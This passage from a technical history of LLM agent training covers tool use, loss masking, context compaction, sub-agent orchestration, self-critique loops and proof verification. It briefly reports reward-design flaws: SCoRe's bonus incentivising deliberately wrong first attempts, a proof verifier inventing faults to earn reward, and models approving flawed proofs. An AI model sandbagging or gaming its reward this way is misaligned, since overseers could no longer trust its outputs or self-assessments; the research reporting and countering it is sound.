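A year before ReAct, OpenAI trained WebGPT (2021) to answer questions by operating a text-based web browser. The model learned by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning on human judgements of its answers, but it did not write out thoughts between its actions. The chatbots BlenderBot and Sparrow were also trained to decide when to call outside software. As with scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, training came first and prompting then made the technique easier to use. WebGPT depended on costly human feedback, while a ReAct prompt only required somebody to do a handful of tasks and type what they were thinking beside each action.

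Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, reduced the need for human examples in training too. They prompted a model to insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results helped the model predict the words that followed, and fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included. The model learned which tool to call, when to call it, what to send and how to use the result. In *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, a history of these methods, the blogger loafengr points out that such training moves decisions about the scaffold into the model, but the scaffold still has to run the calls.

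FireAct, a 2023 project that included Yao, extended ReAct's fine-tuning experiment by distilling from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 77% higher on HotpotQA after fine-tuning on only 500 traces from GPT-4 running inside a scaffold.

Many people first encountered tool loops through AutoGPT, an open-source program released in the spring of 2023. A user gave it a goal, and it called GPT-4 repeatedly to set subtasks, use tools and choose the next step. AutoGPT often repeated steps or drifted from the goal without finishing anything. Yao and colleagues had seen a similar problem in ReAct's traces. AutoGPT's code could keep calling the model indefinitely, but GPT-4 had not been trained on long runs of this kind and was poor at detecting when it had stopped making progress.

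Training models to format tool calls was easier. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of its models fine-tuned for function calling. A developer describes the available functions, and the model determines whether one would help and, if so, writes a structured request. Fine-tuning replaced the worked examples that had taught models like PaLM to write calls such as `search[Milhouse]`. The developer's program still had to run the function and return the result.

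### Reinforcement learning on whole runs

A model that trains on other agents' traces also picks up their habits of searching too much or giving up too soon. With reinforcement learning, the model can practise using the tools itself and receive a reward that depends on the whole run. OpenAI used this method on difficult browsing tasks to train deep research, an agent released in February 2025 that writes reports from web sources. It also used reinforcement learning to teach o3, a reasoning model released that April, how and when to use tools. Search-R1 (2025), an open academic version of the idea, trained models to search while reasoning and rewarded them for correct final answers.

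Agents trained like this can still follow the ReAct pattern closely. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search and browse the live web through a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,000 successful traces and then used reinforcement learning on about 6,000 questions. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.2 \times R_{\text{format}},$$

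where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{format}}$ encourages the model to keep to the ReAct format. In 2022 Yao and colleagues obtained that format with hand-written examples. Here it has become a term in the reward.

Long runs are hard to learn from because a single score covers all their steps. Suppose an agent makes nineteen sensible searches and then misreads the last page. GRPO, described earlier, gives every token in a run the same $A_i$, so it discourages the sensible searches as strongly as the misreading.

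Context distillation looks like a solution, since it compares the student with a prompted teacher at every token. But a teacher that sees helpful evidence in its prompt has little reason to search. Wu and colleagues measured this on 50 training questions:

| In the model's prompt | Correct answers | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 46% | 17.7 |
| Question and key evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
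| Question, evidence and answer | 96% | 2.4 |

A student trained to match the better-informed teacher learns to stop searching early, and then does badly when it isn't given the evidence. Wu and colleagues tried direct matching, and it did worse than plain GRPO. So a prompt that improves a model's answers is not always worth distilling, because if it works by letting the model skip a procedure, the student learns to skip it too.

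Their solution was to let the final score decide whether to encourage or discourage a run, and to use the teacher only to adjust how strongly each step counts. In a failed run with a negative $A_i$, they multiply the penalty on a step by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{P_S}{P_T},\ 1+\epsilon\right).$$

$P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to the step, $P_T$ is the probability the teacher assigns to it when given the evidence, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the penalty can grow. If the teacher assigns a search twice the probability the student does, the search gets half the usual penalty. If the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does, the penalty rises. Successful runs keep their ordinary reward. After 100 training steps, this method matched or beat plain GRPO after 200.

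### Why developers mask tool results

Much of the text in a tool-using trace comes from websites, files and programs, and the model only reads it. Developers usually mask this text during training. It stays in the input, so the model can use it to choose the next action, but the model isn't trained to write it or to avoid writing it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the masked loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

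where $y_t$ is a token in the trace, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. Without the mask, the model would also practise writing search results. It never needs to do this in use, because the software supplies the real ones, and a model that has practised it may invent an observation where it should wait for one. Masking isn't essential for training to work, however. Yao and colleagues trained their models to reproduce the observations along with the thoughts and actions, and still got the improvements described above. Their observations were short passages from Wikipedia, so the cost was probably small.

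The argument for masking is stronger in reinforcement learning, because it follows from the mathematics. Let $\tau$ be a run in which the model takes action $a_t$ in context $c_t$ and then receives observation $o_{t+1}$. The probability of the whole run is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability of choosing each action and $P$ is the probability that the outside world responds as it did. To find out how a change in the weights $\theta$ would affect the chance of such a run, one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and differentiates it. The weights have no influence on how Wikipedia responds to a given query, so every term with $P$ disappears:

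$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t).$$

When a tool-using model is trained with reinforcement learning, the update should include only the tokens the model wrote. Suppose a run contains 500 tokens from the model and 4,500 from web pages. If all of them counted equally, nine tenths of the terms in the update would concern text the model did not choose. Training would make the model more likely to write out those pages from memory after a success, and less likely to after a failure, even if everything in them was true. Search-R1 masked retrieved text and found that this made training more stable and improved the results.

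### Summarising a full context window

Another problem is that an agent that reads many files and web pages during a long run will eventually fill the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Scaffolds have dealt with this by deleting old material or by compaction, which means prompting a model to write a summary and continuing from that.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a simple scaffold rule can improve a model's results. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, K2.5 answered 60.6% correctly with no context management and 74.9% when the scaffold cleared out old material using a rule called "discard-all". The weights were the same both times, so the 14-point gain came from the scaffold.

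OpenAI was early to announce that it had trained a model for compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes a coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The surrounding program, Codex, still manages the process. When a session nears the context limit, Codex compacts it and gives the model a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. It gives benchmark scores only with compaction turned on, so the announcement doesn't show how much the training contributed.

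The company behind the coding tool Cursor has published much more detail. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, which Cursor published in March 2026, explain how the company's coding model Composer learned to summarise its own work:

1. Composer works on a task until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request for a summary.
3. Composer thinks about what to keep and writes the summary.
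4. The harness starts a new context with the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and a count of earlier summaries, and Composer goes back to work.

During training, a single run can contain several of these cycles. The final reward applies to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out an important error message and the final code fails as a result, training makes similar summaries less likely. Nobody has to specify what a good summary contains, because training reinforces summaries that tend to lead to working code.

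Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned compaction prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model, Composer, needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On hard programming tasks, the trained method also halved the error that compaction caused. This is a clear case of absorption, because most of the long prompt's instructions had become unnecessary. However, the comparison comes from Cursor's own benchmark, and Composer had practised its own style of summary many times.

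In one test, an early version of Composer 2 had to get the video game *Doom* running on an unusual simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. One of its summaries listed the files it had changed, the errors it had fixed and the most likely causes of the remaining crash, under a heading about what was left for "the next assistant" to do. After compaction, the model depends on these notes to continue the task.

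Composer 2 still depends on its harness, which measures the length of the context, prompts the model for a summary, stores the plan and runs every command. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model in the same harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, so that training would resemble real work as closely as possible. Composer lost reward for adding items to its to-do list and leaving them unfinished. At one point in training, it began to neglect its other tools and do everything through the command line. The researchers watched for such habits and sometimes corrected them with extra rewards.

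### Dividing work among sub-agents

A single agent works through its steps in order, which is slow if it has to gather information on a hundred companies. Developers therefore built scaffolds in which one copy of a model, the orchestrator, gives parts of a job to other copies, called sub-agents, that work at the same time. In many early systems, people chose the sub-agents and their roles in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system where the orchestrator creates sub-agents while it works and chooses their roles, tools and instructions. Creating a sub-agent is then another action the orchestrator can take, like running a search.

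Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, to direct sub-agents. Kimi's announcement says that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 tool calls, without predefined roles or a human-designed workflow. Moonshot trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents' weights frozen.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents because of the same difficulty of assigning credit that Wu and colleagues faced, now spread over many agents. The final answer can be right even though some sub-agents did poor work, or wrong even though most did well, so training them all on it would reward and penalise the wrong ones and could make training unstable. Moonshot therefore treated the sub-agents' reports as observations and left their runs out of the training objective, which applies the reasoning behind loss masking to whole agents. To save computation,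 Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

A reward for the final answer alone did not reliably teach the orchestrator to delegate. It tended to do all the work itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". The company therefore used a reward with three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

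The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. On its own, this would encourage it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The quality of the final result determines $r_{\text{perf}}$. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so by the end the orchestrator gained nothing from delegating unless it improved the result or saved time.

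Time entered through a limit on what Moonshot calls critical steps. If stage $t$ of a run has $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps by the orchestrator and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps by sub-agent $i$, the total is

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_t \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right).$$

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step starting three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 53 steps, but only 31 are critical, because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest sub-agent. Starting a fourth sub-agent doesn't help unless it takes over some of the longest job. If the orchestrator split the 52 sub-agent steps almost evenly among the three, none would need more than 18, and the critical steps would drop to 19.

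Moonshot also designed training tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, but it did so more as training went on, and its accuracy also rose.

With the swarm, K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 74.9% for a single agent using the discard-all rule. On WideSearch, which tests collecting large amounts of information, the swarm raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0% and was up to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare the trained model with and without sub-agents. Without results from an untrained orchestrator using the same scaffold, they don't separate the value of training from that of having many agents. The evidence for the training itself is the rise in accuracy and parallel work, along with the serial collapse that the extra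 rewards were meant to prevent.

In a swarm, the surrounding program still starts each sub-agent with its own context and tools, runs the sub-agents simultaneously, limits their steps and passes their reports back. In the BrowseComp test, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each sub-agent at most 100. Moonshot expanded the system in its next version, released in April 2026, which can run up to 300 sub-agents and make more than 4,000 tool calls on one task, according to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* page.

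Other developers sell agents that delegate work, but it is often unclear whether they trained the agents to do so. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found that K2.5 was the only industrial system it covered whose developers had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also lets a model hand tasks to sub-agents, but the survey counts this only as evidence about the harness, because the documentation describes how to use sub-agents but doesn't establish how the model learned to direct them.

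Some researchers train the sub-agent and freeze the main model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a search agent that finds documents for a larger model whose weights never change. The search agent's reward is the larger model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with the results of a basic search. This can improve a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain, and the search agent's owner can later attach it to a different model.

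## Self-critique: from a second prompt to trained checking

The agents in the previous section detect many of their mistakes through external feedback, such as an empty search result or a program crash. A model that writes an essay or does a sum without tools gets no such feedback, so researchers used the kind of scaffold sketched in the first section, which prompts a model to criticise its own draft and then write a better one.

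A model may catch mistakes in its own draft, even though the critic has the same weights as the writer, because the critic can read the whole draft. The writer has to produce each token without seeing what comes later. Finding a mistake is also often easier than avoiding it.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built this loop with no outside information at all. If $x$ is the task and $y_t$ the current draft, the model $M$ produces feedback and then a new draft:

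$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t).$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining pieces of text. The two prompts $p$ contain worked examples of useful feedback and good revisions. Earlier drafts stay in the input so that the model can avoid repeating their faults. The loop ends after four rounds or when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. It then generated feedback that described the program as slow and suggested the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which it used in the next draft.

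The table gives GPT-4's results on all seven tasks. For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, the figures show how often judges preferred each version. The other tasks have their own measures, such as the share of maths problems solved.

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
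| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

When ChatGPT revised text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds.

Maths was the exception for every model tested. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although it had solved only about 75% of the problems, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

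*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) relied more on outside signals. A Reflexion agent attempts a task, and an evaluator determines whether it succeeded. If not, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The scaffold adds this reflection to the prompt for the next attempt, keeping at most the last three. In ALFWorld, the household game from the previous section, one agent picked up a mug but couldn't find the lamp it needed to examine it. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and the next attempt succeeded.

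The evaluator differed from task to task:

- In ALFWorld, a hand-written rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 games over repeated trials. An agent that just started again after each failure stopped improving after six or seven trials.
- For HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent try again if it was wrong. GPT-4 with ReAct rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions.
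- For programming, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, it fell from 80% to 77%.

The quality of the tests explains the difference between the two programming results. A program that passed all the model's own tests was still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, so on MBPP the agent often stopped too early.

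Shinn and colleagues also measured the effects of tests and reflections separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. With tests alone it stayed at 60%, and with reflections alone it dropped to 52%. Without tests, it couldn't identify programs that were already correct, so it kept editing and broke some of them. The gain and the drop were only four problems each, but larger experiments soon found the same thing.

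### Prompted self-correction without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated earlier self-correction experiments with and without access to the right answers. In the earlier work, including Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, the scaffold used the correct answer to determine when to stop, so the model never got a chance to change a first answer that was right. Huang and colleagues removed this rule and let the model keep or change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds.

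| Model and benchmark | First answer | Corrected, stopping once right | Corrected, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Some of these samples are small (GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each of the first two benchmarks and 100 from HotpotQA), but every score in the last column is lower than the first answer's. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Rewording the request for feedback changed the size of the loss but never produced a gain.

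A little algebra shows why the stopping rule matters so much. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers that correction spoils, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after correction is

$$p(1-h) + (1-p)f.$$

With an answer key, $h$ is zero and accuracy can't fall, however poor the criticism is. On CommonsenseQA's five-way questions, guessing at random among the remaining options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two tries, raising its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% from apparent self-correction. Without the key, correction helps only if $(1-p)f$ is greater than $ph$. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, the model would have to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

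Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of GSM8K problems, and that its changes more often made a correct answer wrong than fixed a wrong one. They conclude that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

They also had two complaints about how others had measured gains. One was that a loop should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

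Huang and colleagues also criticized some first prompts for leaving out part of the task. In Self-Refine's concepts task, the original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, but the feedback prompt had it identify missing ones. Revision raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revising it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

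Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction can change a response's style or make it safer, because models can judge those qualities fairly well.

### Constitutional AI: training on the revised answer

Developers first trained critique into a model on a large scale to make it safer, a few months before Self-Refine appeared. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an Anthropic model that was trained only to be helpful and readily assisted with harmful requests. They wrote sixteen principles about harm and used them in a critique loop. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model's draft recommended an app. The scaffold then prompted the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's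 privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the model advised the user not to do it.

The scaffold had the model critique and revise its reply four times in a row for each of 182,831 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. Bai and colleagues then deleted the drafts, the critiques and the requests for them, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts followed by the revised replies. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. Human raters found the resulting model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful model that had written the drafts, and more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. A later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model used the principles to choose the better of two replies, made it less harmful than the model trained on human judgements too.

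Fine-tuning removed the loop completely. The trained model's first reply is the kind that the loop used to end with. This resembles context distillation, and it avoids the problem that Huang and colleagues found. The model has to judge harm, which it does reasonably well, and only while producing training data, so nobody asks it to reconsider a good answer when it is in use.

The critiques may not have contributed much. Bai and colleagues tried skipping them and asking directly for a less harmful version, which gave worse results with small models but made no noticeable difference with large ones. They kept the critiques partly to get some view of the model's reasoning. The critiques often contained inaccurate or exaggerated complaints, but the revisions were still usually better than the drafts. So most of the improvement in the large models probably came from the instruction to remove harmful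 content, which the first prompt had not included. Self-Refine's concepts task had a similar missing instruction, but here the researchers trained the model to act as if it always had the instruction.

### SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder problem of correcting reasoning without an answer key. Its method, SCoRe, trains Google's Gemini models to answer a question twice. Between the attempts, the model receives a prompt saying that its solution might contain an error and instructing it to correct any it finds. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

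They first tried fine-tuning, which had worked for step-by-step reasoning. They collected many two-attempt traces from Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems and kept those where a wrong answer became right. They also built artificial traces by pairing a wrong solution with a separate correct one. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of all problems where the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

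| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus traces that were right twice | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs that were right twice | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
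| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning a model only on successful corrections gives it no examples of keeping a right answer, so it keeps changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples where both the first and second answers were right can make the model change its answers too rarely. In one case, the model never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

As fine-tuning went on, the model also got better at repairing a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at repairing its own new ones. A similar problem appeared in programming. Gemini 1.0 Pro, fine-tuned on artificial pairs, repaired an older model's faulty programs nearly as well as a model trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%). But its score fell by 1.8 points on a second attempt at its own programs, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

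Reinforcement learning solves this part of the problem because the model always practises on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to correct a bad first attempt or by learning to get the first attempt right and then repeat it with small edits. A model that learns the second way can't correct itself on new problems.

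SCoRe makes correction the better strategy in two stages. At first it rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore can't increase its reward by improving its first answer and has to improve on it. After that, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

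where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2. Being right twice earns 2 points in total, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, being wrong twice earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. Taken literally, this also pays a model to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in the maths experiment, where first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Without the bonus, the second attempt added 2.6 points instead of 4.4.

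In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

SCoRe answers Huang and colleagues directly, since it uses the answer key only during training. Its results also support their diagnosis. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's maths score by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised the score by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. Training improved the model's ability to fix wrong answers more in programming, where the share of HumanEval problems it fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

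On maths, SCoRe was only modestly better than ordinary training. Its second attempt scored 2.6 points higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which got 61.8% right, but used about twice the computation. Second attempts were still a better use of extra computation than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, giving each a second attempt and then voting added 10.5. SCoRe still needed a scaffold to request the second attempt.

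### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

R1-Zero, trained only on rewards for right answers and format, questioned its work without that request. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an "aha moment" that occurred while the model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then reworked the original equation from the start.

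DeepSeek's researchers measured how common this became during training by counting words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", from a list that three experts drew up. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts are weaker evidence of a sudden insight than the name suggests. Responses grew much longer during training, so the number of reflective words would have risen even if their share of the text had stayed the same. At about step 8,200, the researchers also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may partly explain the rise of "wait". Base models may also have occasionally checked their own work before any such training, a possibility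 that a later section examines.

Still, the accuracy reward addresses the problem that Huang and colleagues identified. The model loses the reward if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and gains it if it corrects an error. Over millions of attempts, training favours checking where it tends to help. As with SCoRe, training relies on an answer key that the model doesn't have afterwards.

R1-Zero also avoided SCoRe's difficulty without any bonus for correction, probably because of when each model submitted its answer. SCoRe's model had to submit a complete answer before it could reconsider, and on many problems it could do just as well by getting that answer right and repeating it. R1-Zero submitted one answer at the end, so checking a step as soon as it had written it, or dropping an approach halfway through, could help it get that answer right and earn the ordinary reward.

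### Why loops still help with proofs

By 2025, leading models had this kind of training, and yet a critique loop around them could still make a large difference. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students in which each of six problems requires a full proof. (Yichen Huang is a different researcher from Jie Huang, who led the 2023 study.) Their scaffold works like this:

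1. The model writes a solution under a prompt that stresses rigour and tells it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution.
3. In a separate call, a verifier prompt tells the model to look for problems without trying to fix them. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks support.
4. Optionally, another call removes mistaken complaints from the list.
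5. The model revises the solution, or explains it better if it disagrees with a complaint, and the scaffold returns to the verifier.

The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times in a row, and abandons one that keeps showing serious faults. The researchers run the whole procedure several times on each problem.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems. The evaluation project MathArena had tested the same models by generating 32 solutions per problem and having the model choose the best, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Because these baselines already used 32 attempts, the loop's lead over a single attempt would probably be larger. But the two methods used different amounts of computation, so the comparison doesn't show that using computation for criticism works better than using it for more attempts.

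MathArena later ran the loop on a university competition held after Huang and Yang published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, which raised its rank against 434 human participants from 92nd to third.

Gai and colleagues find it puzzling that such a simple procedure helps such sophisticated models. Huang and Yang offer a partial explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used all of them on its first try at an Olympiad problem. Each further call gave it up to 32,768 more. Some of the benefit therefore came from the extra reasoning tokens, which developers can also provide by raising the limit.

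The verifier also had to be better than the critics of 2023. Huang and Yang report that it seldom missed a critical error and usually caught it when run again, although they did not measure this. Running the verifier repeatedly helps if its misses are independent. A verifier that overlooks a flaw 30% of the time would then pass it five times in a row about 0.2% of the time ($0.3^5$). Repetition doesn't help if the verifier misses the same flaw every time.

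Google's research agent Aletheia uses a similar loop around a version of the reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it also searches the web to check whether the theorems it cites exist. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser solved four open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet made public. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show what the loop added to a single run of Deep Think.

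Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check proofs as well as one to write them. Rewarding right answers, as R1-Zero's training did, doesn't work for proofs, since there may be no final number to check and bad reasoning can still lead to a right number. They also found that models trained with that reward often approved proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

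They began by training that verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (seriously flawed), and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for giving similar scores. But the verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and made its rating part of the reward. The checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

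Then they trained the writer to produce a proof followed by its own assessment. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z.$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the writer's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer's assessment rates it as worthless and explains why, and nothing if the assessment rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. The writer therefore earns the most by fixing its mistakes before it answers, and reporting the ones it can't fix still increases its reward.

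This trained the model to do much of the critic's work itself, but an outside loop still improved the results. On hard problems the model often recognised that its proof was flawed but had too few of its 128,000 tokens left to fix it. A scaffold then gave it back the proof and its assessment and asked for another version, until the model gave its own proof full marks or had made eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the scaffold allowed more attempts. However, the scores came from the verifier that had helped train the model, so they may be somewhat generous.

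For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. It started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. Each round then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments to produce 512 revisions. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. One model did all the writing and checking. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

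## Voting and tree search: from many attempts to one long attempt

The critique loops in the previous section mostly improve one draft at a time. A scaffold can also run a model many times on the same question and compare the results. The simplest way to compare them is a majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, carried out like this:

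1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it reasons step by step.
2. Run it 40 times on the same question, choosing tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ.
3. Read the final answer from each attempt and return the most common one.

If $a_i$ is the answer from attempt $i$, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

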